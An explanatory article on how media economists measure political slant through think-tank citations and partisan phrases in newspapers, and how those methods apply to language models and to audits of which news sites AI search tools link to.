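# Measuring political slant in language models with methods from media economics

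## What slant is and how it is put on a scale

Political slant is a text's measurable lean towards one political side, relative to a stated comparison, which may be another text, another author, or a politician whose views researchers already know. Economists have measured the slant of American newspapers and news broadcasts since the early 2000s by comparing them with speeches in Congress. They place an outlet further right on the scale if its wording or choice of experts resembles that of Republican members, and further left if it resembles that of Democratic members. Researchers have since applied the same methods to text from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of this work is American and uses "left" and "right" to mean the Democratic and Republican sides.

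### Slant, accuracy and opinion

In late 2003, American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. *Ideology in the News Media* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2013) compares three reports of it. Fox News wrote that US forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times wrote that commanders called the killing of "as many as 54" insurgents a lesson to others, and that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera wrote that the commanders had no proof and that the only bodies at the local hospital were civilians'. All three reports could be literally true, yet they leave readers with very different impressions.

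In *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014) define slant by comparing reporting strategies, which are rules that map the facts an outlet has gathered to the report it publishes. Suppose a reader believes that an outlet follows strategy B. If the outlet switches to strategy A without her knowing and her beliefs tend to move to the right, then A is to the right of B. Because the definition compares two strategies, an outlet considered alone has no slant. The definition covers two mechanisms, distortion and filtering. In distortion, the outlet states something false or suppresses a fact that it could have reported. In filtering, the outlet has room for only some of the facts, or must summarise them, and its choice favours one side. The economists know of no systematic evidence on which mechanism is more common, but they judge that filtering plays a large role.

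The early studies aimed to measure filtering. In *A Measure of Media Bias*, Groseclose and Milyo give the example of a 2002 New York Times story reporting that the tax authorities were auditing more of the working poor and fewer people with incomes above $100,000. Every statement in it was accurate, but a liberal would be more likely than a conservative to make them. The same month, the Washington Times reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses, which was also accurate but which no other outlet in their sample mentioned. Groseclose and Milyo call this kind of lean "bias", but they say it has nothing to do with honesty and invite readers who object to the word to substitute "slant".

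Accurate reporting can even make a newspaper score as slanted. Groseclose and Milyo suppose that most of the facts about free trade support it, but that liberals and moderates in Congress mostly talk about its costs. A newspaper that reported a representative sample of the facts would then score to the right of the moderates. Slant and inaccuracy may still occur together in practice. Nakov, Sencar and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* that highly biased outlets are less likely to be factual. But finding this out requires fact-checking, which is not part of a slant index (a number that places a text or its source on a left-right scale).

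A writer's private opinions are distinct from the slant of what they write. Groseclose and Milyo cite a survey in which 7 percent of Washington correspondents had voted for George H. W. Bush in 1992, against 37 percent of the public. Those votes alone tell us little about the correspondents' articles, since reporters may suppress their views or even overcompensate by treating their own side more harshly. Groseclose and Milyo answer that if every reporter wrote objectively, all outlets would have the same slant, and if every reporter overcompensated, a conservative newsroom would produce more liberal news than a liberal one. This is a fair argument against the claim that all reporters do one or the other, but only measuring the articles can show how much reporters' opinions affect them. Similarly, a language model's answers to a political questionnaire need not match the slant of an article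 it writes on request.

Slant is also different from influence, which a slant index can't measure because it uses no data on readers. The reader in the formal definition doesn't know that the outlet has changed its strategy, but a real reader may discount a slant she knows about, or may have bought the paper because she already agreed with it. Gentzkow and Shapiro studied the thousands of American newspapers that opened and closed over the decades. They found that papers raised turnout, but saw no evidence that a paper's political orientation changed how local people voted. Other studies have found that news content affects political attitudes.

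### Why economists wanted a number

Before these indices existed, evidence about media bias came mostly from anecdotes and small studies in which people coded articles by hand. Groseclose and Milyo wanted to place news outlets on the same scale as politicians, so that one could tell, for example, whether the New York Times was more liberal than Senator Edward Kennedy.

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, investigated what causes newspapers to slant their coverage. American limits on media ownership rest partly on the assumption that a newspaper's owner shapes the viewpoints in it. Testing this requires measuring the slant of many papers with different owners and different readers, far more than anyone could code by hand, so they used an automated index, which covered 433 dailies. The politics of local readers accounted for roughly 20 percent of the variation in measured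 slant. The owner's identity accounted for about 4 percent, which they could not distinguish statistically from zero.

Their case on reporters is more indirect because they had no measure of what the reporters at each paper believed. They instead estimate that a paper loses about 18 percent of its variable profit if its slant is one standard deviation away from what its readers prefer. A paper can also hire from a national pool of journalists, so it has little reason to let local staff move its slant away from its readers' preferences. This is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives, while the other two results are measurements.

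### The shared recipe

The indices differ in what they count, but they share a procedure.

1. Choose reference speakers, people whose ideology is on record from something other than their words. In practice these are usually members of Congress.
2. Choose a feature of their speech. A citation-based measure counts the think tanks, policy groups or news outlets that a source cites, and a phrase-based measure counts phrases that one party favours.
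3. Estimate how the use of that feature changes with ideology.
4. Take the new source, count the same feature, and find the ideology at which a reference speaker would be expected to produce those counts.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Let ideology run from 0 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). Suppose that legislators with a score of 20 use a certain phrase in 10 percent of their speeches on taxes, and that legislators with a score of 80 use it in 40 percent. The straight line through these points is

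share of speeches (in percent) = 0.5 × score.

A newspaper that uses the phrase in 30 percent of its tax stories therefore gets a score of 60. The line for a second phrase might imply a score of 50 for the same newspaper. No single score fits both counts exactly, so the researcher computes the score with the smallest overall error. Real indices do this with dozens of think tanks or a thousand phrases. Features whose use changes steeply with ideology affect the result most, and a feature that both parties use equally contributes nothing.

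This method is attractive because nobody has to decide whether a phrase or a think tank is left-wing. People disagree about where the Brookings Institution belongs, for example, but researchers can place it by looking at which legislators cite it.

The last step assumes that the relation between ideology and speech is the same for the new source as for the legislators. This assumption can fail. For example, "natural gas" was among the most Republican phrases in the 2005 Congress, but a newspaper in a gas-producing county will print it often, whatever its politics. With many features, such errors may cancel out, but only if they do not all shift the estimate in the same direction.

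### Congress as the yardstick

The speech comes from the Congressional Record, the official account of what happens on the floor of the House and Senate, which the government has published since 1873. The Government Publishing Office calls it "substantially verbatim" in GPO's *Congressional Record Daily*. Members may correct and extend their remarks before printing, and according to the official guide, *About the Congressional Record*, House members have a separate section for statements they never delivered on the floor. When a member inserted a letter, article or report, Groseclose and Milyo counted it as if the member had read it aloud. But Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2016), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, left out the section of undelivered statements. The editing probably does little harm to measurements of slant, since the edited version is still language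 that the member chose to put on record.

The method also requires the parties to talk differently, and for most of American history they hardly did. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy estimated that an observer could correctly guess a speaker's party from one minute of speech 54 percent of the time in 1873–75, barely better than chance, and 57 percent of the time in 1989–90. By 2007–09 the figure had reached 73 percent. The vocabulary of the 2000s therefore distinguishes the parties much better than that of the 1980s. It is also dated, because the phrases that separate the parties change with the issues.

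Researchers usually measure legislators' ideology from roll-call votes, which record how each member voted. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal advocacy group, has rated members of Congress every year since 1947 by their votes on bills that it selects. A rating of 50 means that the member agreed with the group about half the time, according to Texas Politics, a University of Texas website. Raw ratings are hard to compare across years or between the House and the Senate because the selected votes differ. A member whose views never change can score 60 one year and 75 the next because the later bills were easier for her to support.

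Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder (1999), in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, corrected for this the way a price index corrects for inflation. They estimated how far the scale had shifted and stretched in each year and chamber, then converted every rating to a common scale. The resulting adjusted ADA scores are higher for more liberal members. *Revisiting Adjusted ADA Scores for the U.S. Congress, 1947–2007* (2017) extended the series to 2007. In the version that Groseclose and Milyo use, a centrist member scores about 50, and Joe Lieberman, then a Democratic senator from Connecticut, scores 74.2.

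Few legislators score near the middle of this scale. In 1999, only three of the hundred senators had an ADA rating between 33 and 67. The position of a newspaper with a score of 50 therefore depends a good deal on the curve the researcher fits between two distant clusters of legislators.

ADA ratings are one of several measures of ideology. Koetzle, DiNardo and colleagues, in *The R² = .93*, compared them with the ratings of the American Conservative Union and found that the two track each other closely but differ in systematic ways, so the scores partly reflect the politics of the rating group. DW-NOMINATE, described in Voteview's *About the project*, doesn't rely on a rating group. It places legislators on a map so that those with similar voting records are close together. For their main newspaper index, Gentzkow and Shapiro used George W. Bush's share of the 2004 presidential vote in each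 member's district or state rather than votes in Congress, then checked that their results held up with two roll-call measures. The choice of ideology measure thus seems to matter little, at least for their results. It does change the units and direction of the scale, since a high adjusted ADA score is liberal and a high Bush share is conservative.

### From published pages to text on request

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and repeats the process. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. A model with only this training is a base model,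 and it will continue the opening of a newspaper column as a column or the opening of a senator's speech as a speech. A conversational model is trained further, typically on example dialogues and ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and reply to users. This later training can change the model's choice of words and how readily it takes a side, so a base model and the conversational model built on it may differ in slant.

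Gentzkow and Shapiro counted phrases in what newspapers had printed during 2005. That text was already fixed, so anyone who searches the same archives should get much the same counts. A language model has no such archive. It produces text when someone makes a request, and a different request, or the same one sent again, yields different text. Developers do keep logs of users' conversations, but the replies in them also depend on what the users happened to ask. A researcher who wants to measure a model must therefore first write or collect a prompt set, the requests that will produce the measured text.

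This also changes what can count as the model's own slant. When the New York Times ran a story on tax audits and other outlets did not, the choice of story was part of its slant. When a user asks a model about tax audits, the user has chosen the topic, so the model's output can lean only through its facts, sources and words. These still carry plenty of partisan signal. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy found that the recent growth of party differences in speech comes more from different words for the same topic than from different topics. But some of the model's wording may come from the user, since someone who asks about the "death tax" rather than the "estate tax" may well get that phrase back in the answer.

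A language model's score therefore depends on what the index captures, where zero lies on the scale, and which prompts count. The index may capture something other than politics, because a model's wording can resemble one party's for unrelated reasons. The method gives only relative positions, so it does not establish a zero point. The choice of prompts matters because the model produces the measured text in response to them.

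## Counting citations, in newspapers and in AI answers

The best-known citation-based measure comes from Groseclose and Milyo, who scored twenty American news outlets. A newspaper that cites think tanks in the same proportions as Senator Lieberman does gets roughly his score. The method only partly applies to chatbots, because many of the sources in a chatbot's answer come from a search engine. A page that the search engine never returns will seldom appear in the answer, whatever the model's lean.

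### What counted as a citation

Groseclose and Milyo started from a website's list of 200 prominent American think tanks and policy groups, which included both research institutes such as the Brookings Institution and campaigning organisations such as the National Rifle Association and the Sierra Club. With their assistants, they searched the Congressional Record from 1993 to 2002 for members who cited any of these groups, then searched news stories and broadcast transcripts for the same names. For each outlet they chose a period that they expected to yield at least 300 citations. Some coding decisions called for judgement, so they recruited assistants so that supporters of Al Gore coded about half of the data and supporters of George W. Bush the rest.

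Groseclose and Milyo wanted to count a citation only when the speaker treated the group as a disinterested expert. They therefore dropped citations that merely criticised a group, which made up about 5 percent of citations in Congress and 1 percent in the media. They also dropped citations that gave the group an ideological label, as in "Even the conservative Heritage Foundation favors this bill" (2 percent in Congress, 5 percent in the media). They didn't count a report that a group had filed a lawsuit or elected new officers, but they did count a quotation about national policy in the same story. They excluded editorials, letters and book reviews because few people dispute the slant of an editorial page, and because opinion writers sometimes quote think tanks sarcastically, which a coder can easily miss.

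Excluding labelled citations changes the scores by a few points. The New York Times and CBS Evening News labelled conservative groups more often than liberal ones, and Fox News' Special Report did the opposite. When Groseclose and Milyo put the labelled citations back in, the Times moved 3.8 points to the right and Special Report 1.8 points to the left. They prefer the estimates without these citations because they regard lopsided labelling as itself a kind of slant.

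Legislators who cited the Heritage Foundation had an average adjusted ADA score of 20.0, those who cited Brookings 53.3, and those who cited the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities 88.3. Most averages match the groups' reputations, but the American Civil Liberties Union averaged 49.8, slightly to the right of the political centre as the study defines it. The ACLU had opposed a campaign finance bill, and conservatives who also opposed the bill often quoted the group. Senator Mitch McConnell alone supplied more than an eighth of its citations in Congress, and without him its average rises to 55.9. Dropping the ACLU barely changes the outlets' scores, but a temporary alliance like this one can change what a citation indicates about the speaker.

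### From counts to a score

Let x be a legislator's adjusted ADA score. Groseclose and Milyo suppose that when the legislator cites a group, the appeal of group j is

a_j + b_j x + a random term.

Here a_j stands for whatever attracts speakers of every ideology to the group, such as a reputation for careful research, and b_j for how its appeal changes as speakers become more liberal. Under a standard assumption about the random terms, the probability that the legislator picks group j is

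P(j) = exp(a_j + b_j x) / Σ_k exp(a_k + b_k x),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the groups. For legislators, voting records supply x. For a news outlet the same formula holds with an unknown score, c, in place of x. A computer then searches for the values of every a, b and c that together make the actual citations of the legislators and the outlets as probable as possible.

Two groups are enough to show the arithmetic. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the denominators, which leaves

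ln(citations of group 1 / citations of group 2) = (a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) x.

Take the invented values a₁ − a₂ = −2 and b₁ − b₂ = 0.04. A legislator with a score of 50 cites the two groups equally often, because −2 + 0.04 × 50 = 0. A newspaper that cites group 1 twice as often as group 2 gets the score

x = (ln 2 + 2) / 0.04 ≈ 67,

and one with the opposite ratio gets about 33.

Only differences between the a's and between the b's affect the probabilities, so Groseclose and Milyo could set both numbers to zero for the Heritage Foundation and measure every other group against it. The American Enterprise Institute's b was 0.026 and Brookings' was 0.038, so the more liberal a speaker is, the more likely they are to cite Brookings rather than the Institute. Brookings isn't necessarily left of centre, though, since both groups could be on the left or both on the right.

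The formula also addresses two common complaints, that the list contains too many groups from one side and that the majority party may get more speaking time. A surplus of conservative groups would raise the conservative share of citations in both the newspapers and Congress, and the method only compares the two. Cutting Lieberman's speeches in half would halve his citations without changing their proportions, and the formula uses only the proportions.

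Groseclose and Milyo estimated separate numbers for the 44 groups that the media cited most and pooled the rest into six clusters, because estimating them for every group would have taken more than two weeks of computing per run. When they varied the number of clusters from two to eight, the average score of the twenty outlets stayed between 60.7 and 63.7.

### The scores

The table gives the scores of the main outlets with some politicians for comparison. Higher is more liberal.

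| Outlet or politician | Score | Standard error | Period of the outlet's citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal (news pages) | 85.1 | 3.9 | Jan–May 2002 |
| *Average Democrat in Congress* | 84.3 | | |
| *Joe Lieberman* | 74.2 | | |
| CBS Evening News | 73.7 | 1.6 | Jan 1990–Jun 2003 |
| New York Times | 73.7 | 1.6 | Jul 2001–May 2002 |
| Los Angeles Times | 70.0 | 2.2 | Jun–Dec 2002 |
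| Washington Post | 66.6 | 2.5 | Jan–May 2002 |
| NPR Morning Edition | 66.3 | 1.0 | Jan 1992–Jun 2003 |
| USA Today | 63.4 | 2.7 | Jan–Sep 2002 |
| NBC Nightly News | 61.6 | 1.8 | Jan 1997–Jun 2003 |
| ABC World News Tonight | 61.0 | 1.7 | Jan 1994–Jun 2003 |
| Drudge Report | 60.4 | 3.1 | Mar 2002–Jul 2004 |
| PBS NewsHour | 55.8 | 2.3 | Nov 1999–Jun 2003 |
| Fox News' Special Report | 39.7 | 1.9 | Jun 1998–Jun 2003 |
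| Washington Times | 35.4 | 2.7 | Jan–May 2002 |
| *Average Republican in Congress* | 16.1 | | |

Eighteen of the twenty outlets score above 50.1, the estimate for the average American voter, though whether that score should count as unbiased is a separate question. All but one fall between the average Republican and the average Democrat. The exception is the Wall Street Journal, which scores as more liberal than the average Democrat even though its editorial page is famously conservative. Groseclose and Milyo explain that their score covers only the paper's news pages, and that another study, of headlines about the economy, also found those pages among the most liberal of ten large newspapers.

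Groseclose and Milyo point out that their ordering of the outlets mostly agrees with reputation, but this isn't fully independent evidence, because they used reputation to help choose which version of their model to report. They also ran the model counting sentences instead of citations. In that version the Washington Times rises to 48.0 and ABC's Good Morning America falls from 56.1 to 45.4, which makes the Washington Times the more liberal of the two. They had good technical grounds for rejecting this version, since one long quotation can swamp the count, but they also gave its disagreement with common wisdom as a reason.

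### Do journalists and legislators cite for the same reasons?

The model uses the same a_j and b_j for journalists as for legislators, which assumes that journalists and legislators who are equally liberal have the same citation patterns. Nyhan (2012), in *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, argues that this assumption is doubtful and that the main result depends on it.

In the two-group example, suppose that journalists are 1.5 times as likely as equally liberal legislators to prefer group 1, for reasons unrelated to politics. This adds ln 1.5, or about 0.4, to the right-hand side of the equation. The newspaper with the 2:1 ratio then has a true score of 57, but the method still gives it 67, so a modest professional preference causes a ten-point error in measured ideology.

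Such a preference could come from expertise. Reporters often need someone who knows the details of the tax code, and Nyhan suggests that the liberal groups on the list may have more such specialists. A reporter might call the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities about a technical budget question without calling Heritage. A story on racism may quote the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and nobody from an opposing group, and few readers would expect it to quote one.

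Groseclose and Milyo had anticipated this objection. They note that the error could run in either direction, depending on which side has the better experts and who cares more about expertise. They also tested it by letting news outlets favour groups that don't invite the public to join, whose staff have titles such as "fellow" or "economist", and whose headquarters are not on K Street, the Washington street known for lobbying firms. The average score moved by less than three points. Nyhan replies that some conservative think tanks have copied the outward signs of scholarship without the substance. The Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, falls in the same category as RAND when judged by membership and job titles. He is right that these are poor measures of expertise, so we can infer little from the small change about how a good measure would affect the scores.

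Marketing could have the same effect. Heritage works hard to reach legislators, and if it succeeds, members of Congress will cite it more than the press does. Legislators cited Heritage 369 times and the media cited it 288 times, while Brookings had 320 citations in Congress and 1,392 in the media. The National Taxpayers Union, a low-tax campaign group, had the most citations in Congress, with 566, but only 63 in the media. These gaps could reflect journalists' politics, the groups' outreach or the kind of work each group does, and the counts alone can't show which. In his 2011 book *Left Turn*, Groseclose answers that the citation scores correlate with Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase-based scores, but only six newspapers appear in both studies, and the correlation depends on which of them one includes.

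Nyhan's remaining objection is that the citations cover different periods. The congressional citations span ten years, while those from several newspapers span less than one, mostly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Bush administration officials dominated the news in those months. If a reporter balanced a quotation from an official with one from Amnesty International, only the Amnesty quotation would be counted, and a balanced article would look liberal. Nyhan also cites John Gasper, who re-examined the method in 2011 and found that the outlets' estimated positions were not stable over time.

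Groseclose challenged his critics to correct the supposed error, rerun the analysis and publish the result. Nyhan answered that nobody can do so with these data, because the shared a's and b's link the outlets to Congress. This seems correct. If journalists had their own a_j for every group, the data could still show how far apart two outlets are, but not where either stands relative to a senator.

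Groseclose and Milyo also argue that their method does not make every outlet look too liberal. If it did, the outlets they found most centrist would really be conservative, and John Kerry's campaign would probably not have accepted presenters from those outlets as moderators for three of the four debates in 2004. But campaigns have many reasons to accept a moderator, and one presenter is a poor guide to the think tanks that a whole programme cites.

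They also say that the objections don't change the ranking of outlets. This is true for expertise and marketing if they affect all outlets equally, as in the two-group example, where every newspaper would shift by the same ten points. But it isn't true for dates, because the data cover different periods for different outlets. The gap between CBS Evening News and NPR's Morning Edition, each with more than a decade of data, is therefore more trustworthy than the Journal's score of 85.1. Both are more trustworthy than the claim that the press as a whole is a dozen points to the left of voters.

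### Names in prose and links from a search tool

A chatbot can cite a think tank by naming it in its own prose, as a reporter would, or by linking to the group's website. When a chatbot answers without searching the web, any name in the answer comes from the model and the user's request. When it searches, software sends queries to a search engine, and the model writes an answer with links to some of the pages the engine returns. The search engine varies by chatbot. Claude searches with Brave, while Gemini uses Google's own index, according to *AI-Amplified Narratives* (Siskind, 2026), a report from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a policy institute in Washington.

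An answer's links can have a different slant from its text. When Siskind's team asked ChatGPT which parts of Gaza were under Israeli military control, it answered that more than 50 percent of the territory was. One linked page gave the figure as 70 percent and the other as about 81 percent. The answer would have looked more partisan if judged by its links than by its wording.

Groseclose and Milyo had a similar problem with the Drudge Report, a website that consists mostly of links to other outlets' stories. Only five of its 311 think tank citations were in reports that Matt Drudge wrote himself, so its score of 60.4 reflects the stories he linked to. That score is close to the average of all twenty outlets. Drudge chose his links by hand, whereas in a chatbot a search engine makes the first selection and the model chooses only from those results.

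The coding rules carry over to prose fairly well and to links rather badly.

| Rule for newspapers | Groups named in a model's prose | Links from a search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drop citations that only criticise the group | Still makes sense | Needs a reading of the sentence beside each link; a list of addresses is not enough |
| Drop citations with an ideological label | Makes sense, but may discard much of the data if the model labels groups routinely | Seldom applies, since a label belongs to the prose |
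| Ignore reports of what a group did | Still makes sense | Hard to apply, because a link may support nothing more than a date |
| Leave out editorials | Becomes a rule about requests: leave out those that ask for one-sided text | Needs a check of every page, because news sites also host opinion pieces |
| Use legislators' citations as the scale | Possible with recent speeches | No close counterpart, since most links go to news sites and not to think tanks |

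A model's habits could also distort the comparison in ways a newspaper's do not. Suppose a conversational model always names one group from each side when asked about a policy dispute. Its citation ratio is then 1:1, which gives a score of 50 with the invented numbers above. But if a₁ − a₂ were −1 instead of −2, because group 1 was more popular with legislators of every ideology, the same habit would give a score of 25. A model that cites the two groups equally gets the same score as a legislator who would do so, and that score need not be near the centre.

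None of the AI studies discussed here fits Groseclose and Milyo's model to a chatbot. Doing so would require citations from recent Congresses, a set of policy prompts, and answers written with the search tool switched off. The existing audits count links and rate the political slant of the linked sites by who reads or shares them, or by human experts' judgments.

### Which news outlets AI search tools link to

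The largest of these audits, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), uses data from a website where users put a question to two AI search systems and could vote for the better answer. Between March and May 2025, the site collected about 24,000 conversations with twelve models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The models' answers contained 366,087 links, of which 9 percent went to news outlets.

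Yang scored the outlets' political slant using a dataset that matches more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their voter registrations. An outlet that only registered Democrats share gets −1, and one that only Republicans share gets +1. Outlets below −0.33 count as left-leaning and those above +0.33 as right-leaning. Left-leaning outlets received 26.3 percent of the news links from Google's models, 23.6 percent from Perplexity's and 14.5 percent from OpenAI's. Right-leaning outlets received 0.8, 1.2 and 0.3 percent. Most of the remaining links went to outlets in the centre.

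Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. The imbalance is large, and it persisted in regressions that controlled for the question's topic and purpose and the user's country. But "left-leaning" here describes the Americans who share an outlet on Twitter, which produces some odd labels. The most frequently linked left-leaning sites include El País, Le Monde, The Hindu, the Chinese portal Sina and the Russian business site RBC. Americans who share foreign news may well tend to be Democrats, but that is little evidence of how Sina covers American politics. This scale is also not interchangeable with Groseclose and Milyo's, since it puts the New York Times in the centre and theirs puts it next to Lieberman.

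The percentages also lack a baseline. A quarter of the links would be a large excess if left-leaning outlets published a tenth of the news that a search engine could find, but it would match the supply if they published a quarter. Yang reviews earlier audits of Google's ordinary search results that found a similar tilt before chatbots were involved.

Only systems from the same company linked to much the same outlets. Reuters received 22.8 percent of the news links from OpenAI's models and the Associated Press 12.2 percent, while neither exceeded 2 percent at Google or Perplexity. Since most of the questions were not about politics, Yang attributes the patterns mainly to the systems and less to what users asked. But each system combines a language model with a search tool, and Yang says the data can't show which is responsible.

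### Two citation mixes from one model

A citation score may reveal little about the model itself, as an audit from Iceland shows. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested a public information service that used Google's Gemini models before the country's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. They asked it 287 questions, let it search the web, and used a national survey of media use to score the Icelandic news outlets it cited. An outlet's score is the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left, relative to the whole population.

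The 153 references matched to a surveyed outlet had an average score 0.17 to the right of the population. The tilt appeared for every type of question. The service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source.

The researchers also tested the effect of adding a list of trusted websites to the instructions, using the same questions, model and search tool and a nearly identical prompt. The list had a weak effect, raising the share of links to listed sites from 12 to 21 percent. But the rightward tilt did not appear in this experiment. The average score was −0.01 with or without the list, and RÚV received 50 citations in each version.

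The experiment and the service ran a few days apart, and the experiment required the model to return its sources as a structured list, whereas the service took them from references the model had written into its answers. Einarsson and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered, and conclude that the mix of citations depends on the whole configuration, not just the model and prompt. The sample is small, with only nine cited outlets behind the figure of 0.17, and Icelandic politics doesn't correspond neatly to American parties. Even so, either result alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about Gemini.

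The audit also illustrates why the rule against editorials is hard to apply to links. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs checked the sources of 187 web-search answers and judged at least one source untrustworthy in 35 percent of the answers. Several of the flagged pages were on Vísir, a mainstream news portal that the public regards as politically independent, and all of these were opinion pieces by outside contributors. A count by domain treats such pieces and the newsroom's reporting as the same source.

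### Partisan sites in election answers

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several tests looked for websites with hidden political backing. *Politico* published one by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), the test covered 168 answers from seven chatbots to election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that resemble local newspapers. Of these answers, 48.2 percent cited at least one of the sites, and only one described such a site as partisan. ChatGPT had the highest citation rate, at 70.8 percent, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2 percent. Each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so a single answer changes its rate by about four points.

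The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. This three-to-one ratio could come from publishing volume rather than a lean in the models, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they published three times as many articles, a search tool that picked articles at random would produce the same ratio.

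Two reports from the weeks before the vote point in opposite political directions. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, found that ChatGPT's answers drew on such sites while Google's products avoided promoting them. In NPR's test of questions about competitive House races, ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 answers, about half of the total, according to *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published sixteen stories, all about the same Democratic candidate.

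The other report, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), concerns the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election guide controlled by one man. It quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the guide in 22 percent of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. Claude at first relied on established non-profit voter guides, but linked to the Ballot Brief frequently in the second round of tests.

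ChatGPT linked to pro-Democratic sites in one test and to a right-winger's guide in another, in the same election season. A general lean in the model can't easily explain both. A simpler explanation is that few pages address such narrow questions, so any page that does is likely to be cited. Einarsson and colleagues describe research that reached a similar conclusion, that chatbots cite Russian propaganda sites mainly on niche questions where reliable coverage is scarce.

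### How access to pages moves the score

Siskind applies this kind of explanation to foreign state media. In October and November 2025, her team asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tensions over Taiwan, ending each with an instruction to cite sources. A third of the questions were neutral, and the rest were deliberately loaded. State-aligned outlets appeared in 57 percent of the responses. That figure depends heavily on which outlets count as state-aligned. The institute's own experts classified them by hand and included Al Jazeera, which is mostly funded by Qatar's government and alone accounted for 228 citations. The study also does not measure slant in the American sense, because "state-aligned" is not a position between left and right.

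Many large Western newspapers charge for their articles or tell AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, not to visit. Siskind cites a survey by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71 percent of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages to answer questions. Al Jazeera does neither, and its archive has more than a million free articles. The chatbots cited it 65 percent of the time even when the question was slanted in Israel's favour. This suggests that the size and openness of the archive explain the citations better than political sympathy does.

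Blocking AI crawlers can change a citation score by a lot. In the two-group example, suppose a model would link to group 1 twice as often as to group 2 if it could read both websites freely, giving it a score of 67. If group 1 then closes half of its pages to AI crawlers and the model's links to it fall by half, the ratio becomes 1:1 and the score drops to 50, even though the model hasn't changed. If group 2 had closed half of its pages instead, the ratio would have risen to 4:1 and the score to about 85. The direction of the error depends on which side's publishers block more, which none of these audits measures.

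The search index can have the same effect even when no outlet blocks crawlers. When asked a neutral question about casualties in Ukraine, Claude cited a site from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network that did not appear in the first hundred results of a Google search for the same words. The difference could come from Brave's index, the queries Claude wrote, or its choice among the results. Siskind suggests that paywalls and blocks explain her findings but doesn't test this. A test could compare an outlet's citations before and after it blocked crawlers, or compare similar outlets with different policies. Her study would have been poorly suited to such a test because the systems changed while it was running. In October, Claude began to credit some answers to "training data" instead of naming sources.

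The most direct way to separate the model's effect from that of its search tool is to record everything the tool returns. If 25 percent of the returned articles and 25 percent of the links in the model's answers come from left-leaning outlets, the lean comes from the search results. If 40 percent of the links do, the model's selection has added to the lean, although it may have selected for length or clarity rather than politics. Jaidka and Furniturewala came closer to this test than most in a 2025 study summarised by Yang. They connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a news feed and compared it with Google News on more than 80,000 queries across eleven countries. The AI tool's sources leaned left slightly less than those of Google News. This gives no sign that the model shifted an otherwise neutral search to the left, but it doesn't isolate the model's contribution unless both systems drew on the same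 pool of articles.

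## Counting partisan phrases in newspapers

A phrase-based measure uses the words of a text and ignores its sources, so a chatbot's search tool can't distort it in the way described above. Gentzkow and Shapiro built the best-known one to score hundreds of newspapers. Each score uses a newspaper's phrases to estimate how Republican its constituency would be if it were a member of Congress. The measure is good for comparing large groups of newspapers but poor for ranking individual ones, because more than half of the variation in the scores is probably noise.

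### Choosing a thousand phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro downloaded the Congressional Record for 2005 and wrote a script that matched each passage to its speaker. They left out officers such as the Clerk and, unlike Groseclose and Milyo, also left out letters and reports that members had inserted. They lost about 15 percent of the documents because of errors on the source website. They then deleted very common words and reduced the remaining words to their stems, so that "war on terror", "war against terror" and "wars on terror" all became the same phrase. Finally, they counted how often each member used each two-word and three-word phrase.

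This produced millions of phrases, far too many to look up in newspaper archives, and many of them were useless. Members of Congress often say "yield the remainder of my time", for example, but newspapers almost never print it. The phrase "third quarter" is common in newspapers but unlikely to reveal anyone's politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore kept only two-word phrases that appeared in 200 to 15,000 newspaper headlines between 2000 and 2005, and three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 1,000. They also dropped any phrase that appeared in the full text of more than 400,000 documents.

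Gentzkow and Shapiro admit that these cutoffs are arbitrary. As a check, they tightened the headline limits and chose a new list of phrases (*Supplement to “What Drives Media Slant?”*, 2010). Readers' politics then accounted for 19 percent of the variation in slant between newspapers in the same state, compared with 22 percent in the main estimate.

From the phrases that passed the filters, they picked those that the parties used most unequally. For a given phrase, let R and D be the number of times Republicans and Democrats used it, and let R′ and D′ be the number of times they used any other phrase of the same length. The selection uses Pearson's chi-squared statistic:

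χ² = (R·D′ − D·R′)² / [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)].

The numerator is zero if the phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech. The textbook version also multiplies by the total number of phrases, which doesn't change the ranking. Gentzkow and Shapiro took the 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases with the highest values.

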